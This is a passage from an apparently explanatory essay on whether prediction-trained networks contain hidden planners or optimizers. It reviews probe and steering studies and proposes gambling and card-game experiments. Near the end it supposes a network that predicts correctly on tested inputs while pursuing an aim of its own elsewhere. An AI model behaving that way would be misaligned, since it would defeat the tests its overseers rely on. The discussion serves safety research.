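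Some of the behavior came from how Bloom had encoded the view. He coded obstacles as 6 and the goal as 8, so the network's input for an obstacle was three quarters of its input for the goal. Early versions avoided both. A researcher who saw only that failure, and didn't know the numbering had caused it, might have drawn conclusions about the model's aims.

This is good evidence that behavior can look goal-directed without any search behind it, but it is weak evidence about larger models. A one-layer model has little room for planning, and the task hardly rewards it. Bloom also chose training settings that made the model easier to interpret, and calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. Bloom hoped to find something like search in harder tasks, such as mazes.

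### Maps, values and plans in other networks

Researchers have found some of what a planner needs in other networks. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) identifies internal features that reveal which squares of a maze connect. A planner would need such a map, but other methods could use it too. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for plans inside an agent that has no built-in planner, but that agent learned by reinforcement learning to earn reward, so the results don't show what prediction alone produces.

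A planner also needs a way to evaluate its options. Chen and colleagues trained a version of the decision transformer to predict returns as well as actions in the key-to-door task. It revised its estimated chance of success during the episode, and its attention concentrated on moments such as picking up the key. The architecture can therefore evaluate a situation, though this version was explicitly trained to do so.

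A network can contain similar information even when its training included no information about success. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, studied robot policies trained only to imitate. They fitted *linear probes*, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal signals. Given two moments from the same task and time step, a probe correctly identified the one with the better outcome about 92 percent of the time.

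When the probe was used to choose among 16 candidate movements, success on a task where the robot had to push a plate rose from 26.7 to 44.3 percent. But the selector first tried each candidate in a simulator and also used the simulator's reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the probe alone. General image models that had never controlled a robot carried nearly as much information about success, so much of the signal may describe what the camera sees, without any evaluation by the policy.

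The most relevant result is from *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which had language models navigate a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the adjacent squares. A probe used the model's internal signals to estimate how far from the goal each move would leave it. In 34 to 58 percent of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 percent. The probe also did well where the route required a detour, so it wasn't just measuring straight-line distance.

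A bad choice therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the information to make a good one. But an internal evaluation isn't an optimizer if it fails to guide action. Changing the internal signals in the direction the probe reads had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues got more reliable effects from changes based on how the signals naturally differ between better and worse actions. In a simulated web shop, steering one model this way raised its average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

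This matters for a safety proposal by Douglas and colleagues, who suggest preserving incoherence and delusion to limit what a powerful model can do. If the model already has accurate evaluations that it doesn't use when choosing, a modest intervention might remove the limit. However, the models that Luo and colleagues tested had been further trained as assistants, and none of them was conditioned on a return.

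### An experiment that would tell more

The gambling game would make a better test because researchers know both its exact conditional probabilities and its best action. A system would play it differently depending on whether it matches those probabilities, maximizes its chance of earning the requested return, or maximizes its average return whatever the request. The table gives the choice and average return for each kind of system.

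| Return requested | Matches the distribution | Maximizes the chance of the requested return | Maximizes the average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | large gamble, −5 | large gamble, −5 | safe action, 1 |
| 1 | small gamble a third of the time, otherwise safe, −0.17 | safe action, 1 | safe action, 1 |
| −6 | small gamble, −2.5 | small gamble, −2.5 | safe action, 1 |
| 10, never in the data | undefined | undefined | safe action, 1 |

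A request for a return of 1 can distinguish a distribution-matcher from an optimizer that aims for exactly the requested return, but a request for 5 can't. Researchers should read the action probabilities directly from the network instead of estimating them from play. In Paster and colleagues' test, the spread between runs was equivalent to a difference of about 7 percentage points in how often the agent takes the small gamble.

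The next step is to train networks of several sizes on the same records. If they match the distribution, the small gamble's share will settle at 33 percent as the networks grow. If larger networks drift towards optimization, it might fall to 20 and then 10 percent, which would raise the average return to 0.30 and then 0.65. A network that merely exaggerates the most common choice would also play safe more often, but a second dataset would help distinguish it from an optimizer. Suppose the recorded players in that dataset choose the small gamble 60 percent of the time and each other action 20 percent. A distribution-matcher asked for a return of 1 would then take the small gamble 60 percent of the time and average −1.1. An optimizer would still play safe, while a network that exaggerates the most common choice would gamble more often than the distribution-matcher.

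Drift on familiar requests would be surprising, because training penalizes it. Cutting the small gamble's share from 33 to 10 percent would add about 0.2 per example to the prediction loss on examples with a return of 1. A model retrained on its own successes would test whether the measurements can detect drift, since the small gamble's share should fall to 20 percent after the second round and 11 percent after the third.

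Training doesn't specify how a network should respond to requests outside the data, so these requests could reveal more about whether it contains an optimizer. If asked for a return of 10, the network might extend the pattern it learned for 5 and take the large gamble, which averages −5. It might instead ignore the request and choose each action a third of the time, which averages −2.17. Only a consistent preference for the safe action would suggest that it was maximizing the average return.

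Researchers could also change the odds after training. The network must be able to see the change, since a frozen network gives the same output for the same input. Its input should therefore include the odds, and its training should cover many different settings, always with players who choose at random. In the test, the formerly safe action could pay 1 only 20 percent of the time and lose 6 otherwise, with the other actions unchanged. The network is again asked for 1:

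| How the network chooses | Share of small gambles | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the original probabilities | 33% | −3.9 |
| Recalculates the conditional probabilities | 71% | −3.1 |
| Picks the action with the best average | 100% | −2.5 |

The middle result would show that the network combines the odds with the players' habits rather than just recalling an answer, but it would not show planning, since a game with one choice doesn't require any. The three-card game can test for planning. After training on random players, a distribution-matcher conditioned on winning opens with a diamond a third of the time. A network that weighed each opening by how the network itself would play afterward would do so two thirds of the time, and an optimizer always would.

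Researchers could then look for a plan directly by training a probe to predict the network's third card from its activations before it plays the first. Luo and colleagues' results show that a successful prediction would not be enough to establish a plan. The researchers would also have to change the internal signal for the third card from a diamond to a heart, and check whether the network became less likely to open with a diamond.

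### What a clear result would leave undecided

If every network gambled exactly as the formula predicts, that would rule out return-maximizing choices in these games, but a network could still use a planner to predict other planners. The network that gambled one time in nine would pass the same test, because its answers would match the distribution of its own training data. The test also couldn't rule out a network that predicts accurately on every input the researchers try but pursues an aim of its own on others.

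A drift towards the safe action would also be ambiguous, because it could come from search, a learned rule that favors reliable payoffs, or an accident of encoding like Bloom's obstacles. If the choice followed the best action as the odds changed, an accident would be less likely, but a network can learn to compare three averages without being able to plan.

Results from small games would also be hard to extend to language models. People pursuing plans wrote much of the text those models learn from, so training a model to predict it may reward internal planning, which training on records of random gamblers could not do. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, which rewards results directly. If researchers found a planner in such a model, they would still need to find out which stage of training produced it.
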